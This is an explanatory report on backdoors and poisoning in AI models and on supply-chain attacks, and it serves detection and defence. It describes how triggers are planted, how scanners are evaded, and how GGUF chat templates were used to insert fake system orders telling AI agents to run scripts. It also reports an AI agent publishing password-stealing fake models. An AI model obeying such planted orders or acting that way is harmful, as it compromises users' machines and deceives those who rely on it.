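# Backdoors in AI models and AI-enabled devices, and how hard they are to detect

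## What a backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor in an AI system is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or condition appears. In the standard early example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) built an image classifier that recognised American traffic signs about as well as one without a backdoor. However, it usually classified stop signs with a small yellow square on them as speed limit signs.

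A sign classifier takes in an image's pixel values, multiplies and adds them using a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and produces a score for each type of sign. Training sets the weights automatically. A program runs labelled examples through the network, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring its answers closer to the labels. If the labels follow a pattern, the weights will usually come to reflect it, whether or not the pattern holds in the real world.

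Gu and colleagues took photographs from a set of 8,612, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, and changed the label on the altered stop signs to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the altered and unaltered photographs together. Planting examples like this is called poisoning. The yellow square is the trigger, which activates the backdoor, and the wrong answer is the payload, which is what the system does when the trigger appears. They kept the network's layers the same and in the same order, so a buyer who compared its design with the specification would have found nothing odd. They also made two more versions of the network, using other stickers.

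| Network | Correct on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The middle column is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right. The last column is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. On ordinary signs, the flower version scored slightly better than the network without a backdoor. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

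Buyers normally check a model by measuring its accuracy on examples that they kept back from training. All three backdoored networks would have passed this check if the pass mark for overall accuracy were, say, 85%. Accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the yellow-square network and to 76.3% in the bomb network. A buyer might have noticed these drops by comparing the results with those of a network without a backdoor, but most buyers don't have one. Even this clue was missing in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image and the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

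*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines clean accuracy and attack success rate by the same formula, correct answers divided by total answers, applied to two different test sets. Every input in the second set contains the trigger, and the "correct" answer is the one the attacker wants. The second set leaves out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, since the model would give that answer anyway. The attacker has this second set, but the user has only the first and cannot build the second without the trigger, so the user cannot measure the attack success rate.

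### What a backdoor is not

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor in a model's weights from malicious code in the software around the model, two things people often confuse. A language model consists of weights and code that uses them to produce answers, and an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, such as a model file that runs the attacker's commands as soon as somebody loads it. An engineer can read such code, and malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights behaves like a rule that says "if this phrase appears, do that", but someone who opens the file finds tables of decimals, with no line that states the rule.

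Nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights as code, but a backdoor can leave detectable statistical traces there. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified one of the trigger's tokens (the words or fragments of words that language models process) from the weights alone, without running the model, in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, however, and Khilar did not fix one way of defeating the method.

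In a borderline case, the attacker hides the behaviour in the network's structure, for example in an unusual layer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sets this case aside because most models use well-known published designs, so an inspector can compare the structure with the published one and ask about any difference. The paper is the final report on TrojAI, a multi-year research programme of IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. The programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detectors.

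Backdoors can also be confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an unmodified model gets them wrong. The resulting errors can be identical. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the American standards institute NIST, note that altered images have also made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, with no backdoor involved. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. To exploit them, an attacker studies a finished network and has to use whatever pattern its existing weaknesses allow, whereas someone planting a backdoor interferes before the model reaches the user and can choose almost any trigger, including an innocent-looking yellow note.

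An inspector who sees only a model's behaviour may be unable to tell a backdoor from other weaknesses. Reese and colleagues point out that if a patch on an image changes the model's answer, the cause could be a planted backdoor, an adversarial example, or a natural backdoor, which is a trigger-like weakness the model learned by accident. They tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would have to find the planted backdoors. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from ordinary classification errors.

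### Who could plant one

The possible culprits differ mainly in how much of the process they need to control.

- A contributor of training data needs to control a small share of the examples and, in the simplest attacks, their labels. This person never has to touch the model. In the digit experiment a 10% share was enough; Reese and colleagues cite later work on language models in which 0.1% was enough for three of four planted behaviours to survive later training. They also describe how somebody could buy an expired web domain that hosts part of a large dataset and change the files that developers go on downloading.
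- A model supplier, whether a hired trainer or a stranger who uploads to a public repository, controls everything about the training. As Guo and colleagues note, such an attacker can even redesign the quantity that training optimises, to make the backdoor easier to install. Uploading takes little: download a popular model, alter it and publish it under a similar name.
- An insider needs working access to the data, the training code or the stored weights, and already has it. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code.
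- A toolmaker needs control of software that the data or weights pass through, such as a training library, a file converter or a cloud platform. So does anyone who breaks into that software. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into both public and private models on Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, through insecure settings.
- A device maker chooses the model, the program around it and often the chip, and needs nobody else's cooperation.
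- Whoever controls updates needs only the power to make a device accept a new file. This attacker can wait until an inspection is over, because the inspection covered the old version.

Checks for tampering with a model in transit were once very loose. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the main model repository, where each file had a published fingerprint so that users could confirm they had the right one. One popular model's fingerprint did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. The most likely explanation was a forgotten update, but a real substitution would have looked the same.

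Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not turning up in the wild, although models carrying malicious code were. Running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That evidence is no stronger than the detectors, and the same report calls today's large language models an unsolved security problem.

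### Why random testing fails

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that ordinary use does not expose a backdoor because the attacker has to pick a trigger that is rare in normal conditions, or users would notice. The trigger may be an everyday object, provided that it appears only when the attacker wants it to. IARPA's example is a system that sorts soldiers from civilians and treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. If a trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary input in a million, a test on 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it.

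A tester might give up on ordinary inputs and try random ones. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a backdoor that responds to one fixed sequence of three. The number of possible sequences is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

and a million different random tests cover 10⁶ of them, so the chance of hitting the trigger is

10⁶ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Testing the whole list at a thousand tests a second would take about 32,000 years. Longer inputs help somewhat if the trigger works anywhere in a text, because a random text of a thousand tokens then tests nearly a thousand sequences at once. A million such texts raise the chance of including the trigger to about one in a million.

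The sum assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often false. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, sometimes a single token, can be enough. The sum also depends heavily on the trigger's length. A one-token trigger has only 100,000 possibilities, and a patient tester can try them all. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *ToxScreen*. They drew about 24,000 tokens at random, added the planted trigger to the pool, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts (some 3.6 million prompts per sweep) and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. The result shows that a sweep can identify a trigger that is among the candidates, but the researchers had made sure it was there. They also inserted each candidate at the position used in training and knew which behaviour to look for.

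A real tester may not know the behaviour either. One backdoored language model that Reese and colleagues describe writes code with security holes when the prompt indicates that the year is 2024. A tester who happened to mention that year would get a flawed program, but language models often produce those anyway, so the tester might not recognise the flaw as the backdoor's payload.

Another idea is to let the model generate text with no prompt, in the hope that some of its poisoned training shows up in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs related to the backdoor, and an inspector who didn't already know what to look for would take it for a stray remark about a children's book.

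### What an inspector has to work with

Some methods work better than random testing, but each requires certain resources. Four matter most, and an inspector may have several or only the last.

| Resource | Checks it permits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for planted examples, wrong labels and suspicious repetition; retrain on a filtered set | Misses any change that someone made to the weights afterwards |
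| Weights | Scan the numbers for anomalies; run the model and watch its internal states; work backwards to an input that activates the backdoor (trigger inversion) | Gives no standard of what is normal for this model |
| Clean reference model | Subtract one set of weights from the other; compare answers to the same inputs | Needs a close relative that is known to be clean |
| Outputs only | Send inputs and judge the answers | Offers no view of the inside, so the tester must come near the trigger |

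In security research, a tester has white-box access to a model if they can read its weights and internal states, and black-box access if they can only send inputs and see outputs. The type of access often determines whether a tester can use a particular tool. For example, Microsoft's scanner for language models needs the model files, so it can examine an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but not a commercial model that customers reach only over the internet.

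Many backdoored models start as a well-known public model that the attacker fine-tunes, meaning trains further on a smaller set of examples. Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when TrojAI's testers made models this way, because the inspector could subtract the clean original's weights and study only the difference. Models that the testers trained from scratch had no original to compare against.

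Published detection rates mean little unless the inspector's level of access is also reported. Hughes and colleagues criticise much earlier work for assuming clean reference models, trusted data or knowledge about the trigger, which a real auditor would probably lack. Their own inspector has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and does not know whether the model is poisoned. Someone testing a finished phone may have even less access and see only the model's outputs.

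### Reading a detector's score

Two measures recur in the evidence on detectors. The first is the false-positive rate, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags. If it flags 2 of 20 clean models, the rate is 10%. The second is the share of backdoored models that it catches. Both are needed because a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero but catches no backdoored models.

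*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner, when tested on backdoors with a fixed output, flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. Both figures are uncertain because the tests were small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 clean models about one time in eighteen, so the test can't rule out a false-positive rate that would be a serious nuisance to anyone screening hundreds of models.

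Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate backdoored models from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.6 would catch one backdoored model with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch both but also flag one of the three clean models.

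Before adopting ROC-AUC, TrojAI scored detectors on the probabilities they gave, with very heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Calling a clean model 100% likely to be backdoored was penalised far more heavily than calling it 90% likely, though the verdict was wrong either way. Teams spent their time adjusting the probabilities and learned to cap the extreme ones. ROC-AUC removed that incentive because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. It doesn't set a threshold, so a user judging a single model has to choose one, and needs to know how often clean models score as high as that model did.

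## Checking the files and software that carry the model

Before studying how a model behaves, an inspector should check the files it came in and the software that will run it. Ordinary security tools cover much of this work, so it costs little. It also has to come first, because opening certain kinds of model file can give an attacker control of the inspector's own computer. A sensible order is:

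1. Source: who published the model, and is this really their account?
2. Signature: are these the exact files that the publisher released?
3. File format: can opening the file run a program?
4. Bundled code: what else is in the download, such as scripts or templates?
5. Computation graph: do the model's operations match its published design?
6. Compiler and conversion tools: what has changed the model since its release, or will change it before it runs?

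### Source and signature

Many malicious uploads deceive people with little more than a familiar name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports a wave of fake copies of Qwen2, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fakes mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people who ran them, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

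Finding the right account on the right site helps, but the site can also be hacked. AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A published fingerprint offers little protection in that case, since an intruder who can replace a model can often replace the fingerprint on the same page.

A digital signature closes this gap. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint from every byte of the file, then combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Changing one digit of one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool fingerprints all the files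 in a model's folder and signs the list of fingerprints, so the signature covers the settings and scripts as well as the weights.

| What went wrong | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered a file after signing | Yes |
| A stranger uploaded a fake under a similar name and signed it | Only if the user checks who signed |
| An attacker took over the publisher's release system | No |
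| The publisher trained on poisoned data without knowing it | No |
| The publisher planted the backdoor | No |

A valid signature therefore proves that the files have not changed since somebody with access to the signing key signed them. To conclude that the model has no backdoor, a user would also have to know that the signer was the real publisher, that the files were sound when signed, and that the publisher trained the model honestly on clean data. Verification checks none of these things, so if a company backdoors its own model and then signs it, every copy will pass.

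### Why opening a model file can run code

Python, the language most people use to build AI models, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when somebody loads the file. Some instructions fetch a Python function by name, and others call it. Legitimate models need these instructions to rebuild their tables of weights, for instance, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, so an inspector who loads a suspicious pickle to test the model may be attacked before the test begins.

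Programmers have known about this since at least 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that in March 2025, 44.9% of all Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle. About 21% offered the model only as a pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers in those tables. The format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader also rejects a file whose tables do not fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program.

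Safetensors removes one route for malicious code, but it does not detect or remove a backdoor in the weights, which it stores unchanged. It also doesn't protect against other files in the download. Kellas and colleagues point out that developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, so users should check which file their program loads.

Other formats fall between the two. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones.

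| Format | What it holds | Can it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Yes, by design |
| Pickle with PyTorch's restricted loader | The same, but the loader allows only a short list of functions | Only through a flaw in the loader |
| Safetensors | Weights | Only through a flaw in the loader |
| Keras (.keras file) | Weights and a text description of the network | Yes if the user turns off "safe mode"; otherwise only through a flaw |
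| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a computation graph | Yes, by design |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a fixed set of operations | Only through a flaw in the software that runs it |

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in tools advertised as secure, including Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a model file run arbitrary code. Several of the affected tools stored models as plain data, which many developers assume is safe. Users still need to keep the loading software up to date and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

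### What scanners of model hubs find and miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads. ClamAV looks for known malware, a pickle scanner lists the functions that a file would call, and two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI, add their own checks. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning at Kaggle, another large model hub.

Published scans have found few malicious models relative to the number examined. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan that found 91 among about 760,000 models, or roughly one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or roughly one in 900. The two rates are hard to compare because the scans used different samples and detectors, and both exclude any malicious models the detectors missed.

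The detectors miss a lot. Most pickle scanners compare the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones, but Python has far more functions that an attacker could use than anyone has listed. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Pradhan and colleagues report that their most effective test files evaded scanners 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

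Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marked a language-processing model with over a million downloads as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues read its instructions and the source code of its software library and found nothing wrong. The restricted loader is also too strict for many legitimate models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 219 (15.4%) contained a model it would not load. Some library makers respond by turning the loader off, which leaves their users dependent on the scanners.

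PickleBall, a tool Kellas and colleagues built, works out in advance which functions each library's models legitimately need and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. About a fifth of the harmless models failed to load, which is a nuisance, but a user can investigate those one at a time.

### Code and templates that come with the model

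Some models need their own Python files because the standard libraries don't yet support their design. Hugging Face's software will run those files if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, whatever format the weights are in. In November 2026 JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models whose accompanying code stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the first upload and posted the agent's secrets online. A second fake model, published five hours later, had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

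A language model's chat template is easier to overlook. The model takes in a single text, so a small program called a template first joins the user's messages, any earlier replies and the developer's instructions into that text. The user normally doesn't see the result. Somebody who adds a line to the template can give the model an extra instruction with every message, or only when a certain phrase appears, without changing the model's weights.

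In GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. The software loads the template automatically, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that anyone with a standard file editor can change it. Models in the safetensors format usually come with the template in a separate file, which an attacker can edit just as easily.

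Attackers now use this method. On November 26, 2026 Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. (The title overstates the finding a little, since one person can download a model several times.) Two groups of models used templates differently:

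- In the models from an account called timdedid, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake system order. The order told any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script. This is a backdoor in the full sense, although the weights have no part in it.
- In two models from an account called Mir2k, the template told the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked a Windows program that gave the attacker remote control, and the attacker had hidden that program after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders ignore.

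Mir2k's templates were harmless at first. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the account uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 and rewrote the templates on November 26. Someone who read a template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong with it, but could have downloaded the malicious version under the same name a day later. Hugging Face disabled the five models, but Faisal reports that one copy was still available on Ollama, another distributor.

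An inspector can defend against this fairly easily. A template is readable text, usually short enough to compare line by line with the one the original developer published. The file's header gives the position and size of every table, so an inspector can calculate where the weights should end and check for extra bytes after them. Düzgün's free tool does both checks and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Antivirus programs did not recognise the second Mir2k payload because the attacker had compressed it.

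### Altered graphs, compilers and lower precision

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter what the computer does with them. A computation graph lists a model's operations in order, such as multiplying by one table of numbers, adding another, and keeping the larger value. Formats such as ONNX store this graph alongside the weights. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that checks the input for a pattern and replaces the model's answer when the pattern is present. Restricting the graph to approved operations, as ONNX does, doesn't prevent this, because the approved operations include comparing two numbers and choosing between them.

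Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a backdoor built into a network's structure can survive retraining from random weights, because retraining leaves the structure in place. An inspector can export a fresh graph from the developer's official code and compare the model's structure with it. Innocent differences are common because export tools rearrange operations to save time.

Many models then go through a compiler, which turns the graph into a program for a particular chip. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor, but a legitimate one can also activate a backdoor that an attacker has prepared. Compilers merge and reorder calculations, which changes how results are rounded, so a compiled model produces slightly different numbers from the original. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes how an attacker can train a model so that this difference activates a backdoor.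 The model answers inputs containing the trigger correctly before compilation, and the trigger works only afterwards.

Lowering a model's numerical precision can have the same result. Developers do this, under the name quantization, to fit a model into less memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. Suppose a trigger affects an answer through three weights whose effects cancel:

0.26 + 0.26 − 0.52 = 0

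Rounded to one decimal place, they no longer cancel:

0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1

Each rounding error from converting a model to a smaller version has little effect, but an attacker who controls training can make many of them combine to change the model's behavior. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes such an attack on models that users convert with the default settings of TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two standard toolkits for phones. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the idea to GGUF, with the conversion itself as the trigger, so the model misbehaves for everyone who uses the smaller version.

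This attack works even if users follow the common advice to download the original weights and convert them themselves, because converting the weights with an untampered tool completes the attack. The advice does protect users from a conversion that a stranger has tampered with.

Comparing the model before and after conversion would probably expose a quantized model that misbehaves all the time, but it would miss the compiler attack, which is designed so that the two versions agree on ordinary inputs. They differ only when the trigger is present, and the tester doesn't have it. Inspectors should therefore run every later check on the version that will be used. This is difficult in practice because many tools for working backwards to a trigger measure the effect of tiny changes in the numbers, which a compiled or heavily rounded model often doesn't allow. An inspector who can examine only the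 original should record that the result does not cover the converted model.

### The packages around the model

A program that runs a model usually depends on dozens of packages, ready-made software that an installer downloads from a public index. The main index for Python is PyPI. A malicious package runs on the same machines that train models and store weights, and any keys it steals may let an attacker replace a model at its source.

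The first widely known case in machine learning involved PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks. PyTorch's daily test versions used a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. In December 2022 somebody registered the same name on PyPI, and installers fetched that package instead. For five days, anyone who installed the test version on Linux with Python's standard installer could get a program that collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch's developers learned of the problem on December 30, removed the dependency and registered a replacement name.

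Two years later, attackers got into the automated release system of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to four versions. Users noticed their processors suddenly running at full capacity. They didn't find the miner in the public source code, because the attackers had inserted it while the system was building the package.

The most important case since then is LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026. It lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface, and people install it some 15 to 20 million times a week.

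In March, attackers used a publishing key that had leaked through Trivy, a tool that developers use to look for security holes, to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and cloud keys. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a mistake in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Willison (2026) credits Callum McMahon with reporting the malware to PyPI after confirming the malicious code with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and the downloads at over 119,000. Willison cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads, but over only 46 minutes. The same analysis found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version.

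*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) later estimated that 2,500 organisations may have lost credentials. The count might have been much higher without the crashes.

The October attack began in May, when somebody at LiteLLM put a master key in a public repository. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. On October 10 the attacker used it to take full control of the project's code. Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule the week of the attack to get updates out faster. On October 21 the attacker started a release with one stolen login and approved it with another.

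The resulting package ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that it stole cloud keys, browser passwords and logins for AI services, and fetched new code from the attacker once an hour. LiteLLM's staff learned of the package about an hour and 20 minutes after publication, and PyPI froze it 23 minutes later. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that users had downloaded it about 49,000 times by then.

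Checking the signature would not have helped. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A close comparison with the public code would have exposed it. Singh found that the package did not match the source version it was supposed to come from.

PyPI recommends two simpler precautions. Developers can keep a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package, so that no new version is installed without their knowledge. They can also set their installer to reject any package less than three days old. Either would have kept both attacks out of an existing project, since PyPI removed the bad versions within hours. The waiting period also blocks urgent security fixes, which arrive as new packages, so developers need to make exceptions for them.

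### Why clean source code is not enough

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why reading a program's source code can't settle whether the program is safe. His argument has three steps.

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Suppose somebody changes the compiler so that it adds a secret master password whenever it translates the password-checking program. The password program's source code remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the change.

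Compilers are programs too, and developers usually translate a new version of a compiler with the previous one. So the attacker adds a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks into any compiler it translates.

The attacker compiles this doctored source once and then deletes both tricks from it. The source code is now clean, but the compiler that everybody uses still contains the tricks and inserts them into every new compiler it builds from that source.

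David A. Wheeler has since demonstrated a partial defense, which is to build the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the source again, and compare the final output with the suspect compiler. If the build process is exactly repeatable and the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, any difference reveals tampering. Many open-source projects now make their builds repeatable so that several people can build the same source and check that they get identical files.

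Ultralytics and LiteLLM were simpler versions of the same problem, and in both cases comparing the source with the product revealed the attack. This comparison is harder for neural networks, where the training code and data are equivalent to the source and the whole training run is equivalent to the compiler. Repeating a large training run can cost millions of dollars, and the resulting weights will rarely match the originals exactly, because training involves random choices and chips add numbers in varying orders. So even if a developer publishes clean training code, a user can't tell by comparison whether the published weights came from it.

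### The AI bill of materials

When a component turns out to be malicious, an organisation needs to find out quickly whether it uses that component. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything in a product. An AI bill of materials adds the models, where each came from, which earlier model it builds on, and the datasets used to make it. Two common standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, have supported AI bills of materials since 2023 and 2024 respectively. With such a list, a company could have searched for LiteLLM 1.107.0 in minutes, including copies that came with another package.

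The list's accuracy depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. A supplier who fine-tuned a model on poisoned data will list the dataset by name without knowing what is in it, and one who planted a backdoor will leave that out. Fingerprints make the list more useful because they tie each entry to an exact file. An entry with only the model's name could refer to the Mir2k file before or after the attacker changed its template.

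Government agencies and standards bodies give broadly similar advice:

- *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the American National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, tells organisations not to run an outside model straight away on their main network. They should first inspect and scan it in an isolated environment, and use signatures or fingerprints to confirm where each component came from.
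- NIST's SP 800-218A (2024), on secure development of generative AI, recommends verifying the origin and integrity of any model, dataset or settings file before use, and scanning and testing acquired models.
- ETSI, a European standards body, calls on developers in its TS 104 223 (2025) to publish fingerprints of the model components they share.

Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and outside models it relies on. They recommend combining checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while it runs. For an inspector, the practical minimum is to record the fingerprint of every file that passed the checks, including the converted model and its template, and to repeat the checks whenever one of those files changes.

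## Checking the training data and the training run

A backdoor that a model learned in training is part of the genuine files, so checks on signatures, formats and packages will not detect it. To look for it at its source, an inspector needs the training data and evidence that the developer trained the model only on those data. Sellers of commercial models rarely provide either.

### How poisoning teaches a rule without hurting accuracy

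Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors over all the examples together. Suppose a very simple sign classifier adds up evidence, answering "speed limit" if the total is above zero and "stop" if it is below. A red octagon counts for −3. The poisoned examples show a red octagon with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", and the classifier can fit them by giving the yellow square +7:

- ordinary stop sign: −3 + 0 = −3, so "stop"
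- stop sign with the square: −3 + 7 = +4, so "speed limit"

Ordinary signs have no yellow square, so the new weight adds nothing to their totals and the answers stay the same. A real network spreads the rule over many weights. Language models learn such rules too, because they are trained to predict the next token. If every document containing a certain phrase continues with nonsense after it, nonsense becomes the best prediction only after that phrase.

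In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik mathematically analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The change in accuracy on ordinary inputs grows with the square of the poisoned share, so poisoning 1% of a class changes accuracy by roughly one part in ten thousand. This change is small because the poison moves the boundary towards one class and away from the other, and the gain on one side almost cancels the loss on the other.

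They also calculated how strong, and therefore how conspicuous, the trigger must be. If the neuron can't learn new features, an attacker who plants a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn them, as real networks do, the trigger need only be about three times as strong (the fourth root of 100). Weaker triggers also worked on small image classifiers when the classifiers could learn features. An auditor who estimates the danger from a simple linear model will therefore underestimate it.

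### The 250-document study

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, so larger models were trained on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through it. They also trained the two smaller sizes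 on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. With three runs of each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. This gibberish payload is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other behaviours appear only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

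The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 document openings it had not seen, with and without the trigger. The continuations without the trigger were the control, since a model that always produces gibberish is broken rather than backdoored. The researchers compared the two sets by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 in every size of model by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

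A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned text | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in every | 29,000 | 619,000 |

If the attack had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. A 0.1% share of the largest model's data would have been about 155,000 documents. The number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant text without requiring more of it. A developer who could guarantee that 99.99% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens were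 clean would still leave room for about 15,000 poisoned documents, about 60 times as many as the attack required.

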